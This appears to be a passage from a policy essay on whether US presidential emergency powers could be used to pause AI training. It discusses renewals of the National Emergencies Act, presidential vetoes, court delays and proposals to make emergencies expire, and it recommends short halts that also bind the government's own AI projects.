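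A state might also cite AI safety as a pretext to cripple a competitor. Yudkowsky's ban offers a simple check on this because it would also bind the attackers, so a country that bombed a rival's data centre while training its own large models would not be enforcing the ban. A government that threatens its own companies can raise the same suspicion. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that when Hegseth threatened Anthropic, Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the Defense Production Act to help officials "extort American companies".

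### Emergencies that don't end

An emergency declared over superintelligence would have no clear end, unlike a flood emergency, which ends when the water goes down. Superintelligence would remain possible as long as people had chips and knew how to train models, so a president could always say that the danger had not passed.

The National Emergencies Act was supposed to prevent permanent emergencies. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents routinely renew them. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025. Congress can end an emergency by passing a resolution, but since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling the president has been able to veto it. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. A president therefore needs the support of only thirty-four senators to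 keep an emergency going. Trump can veto a bill to halt AI development, but a later president who imposed a halt through emergency powers could use the same veto to keep it in place against the wishes of most of Congress.

Courts can strike down unlawful emergency orders, but not always quickly. The steel companies won in eight weeks, whereas importers paid Trump's emergency tariffs for about a year while the case went through the courts. An unlawful order to stop training could stay in force for an entire pause before a court ruled on it. Judges would also struggle to assess secret evidence about what a model could do. Even a successful lawsuit may leave the declared emergency in place. After the tariff ruling, Trump withdrew his tariffs on countries that supplied oil to Cuba but kept the emergency he had declared over Cuba, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc.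 v. Trump*.

Some members of Congress from both parties would make emergencies expire after 30 days unless both houses voted to continue them. The Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposes a stricter rule: the legislature would have to renew emergency powers every two months, by majorities of 60, then 70, then 80 per cent. But renewal votes don't guarantee that emergency powers will end. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, French legislators extended a state of emergency six times, and they wrote some of its powers into ordinary law before it ended two years later.

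These limits would suit a short emergency stop better than a long halt. After a serious accident, a president could suspend training for 30 days while Congress held hearings and voted. A ten-year halt would need an ordinary law, because hardly any policy could keep the support of 80 per cent of legislators for that long. An emergency order should also cover the government's own AI projects. If it stopped only private companies, the president could gain sole control of the most capable models and a reason to prolong the emergency.
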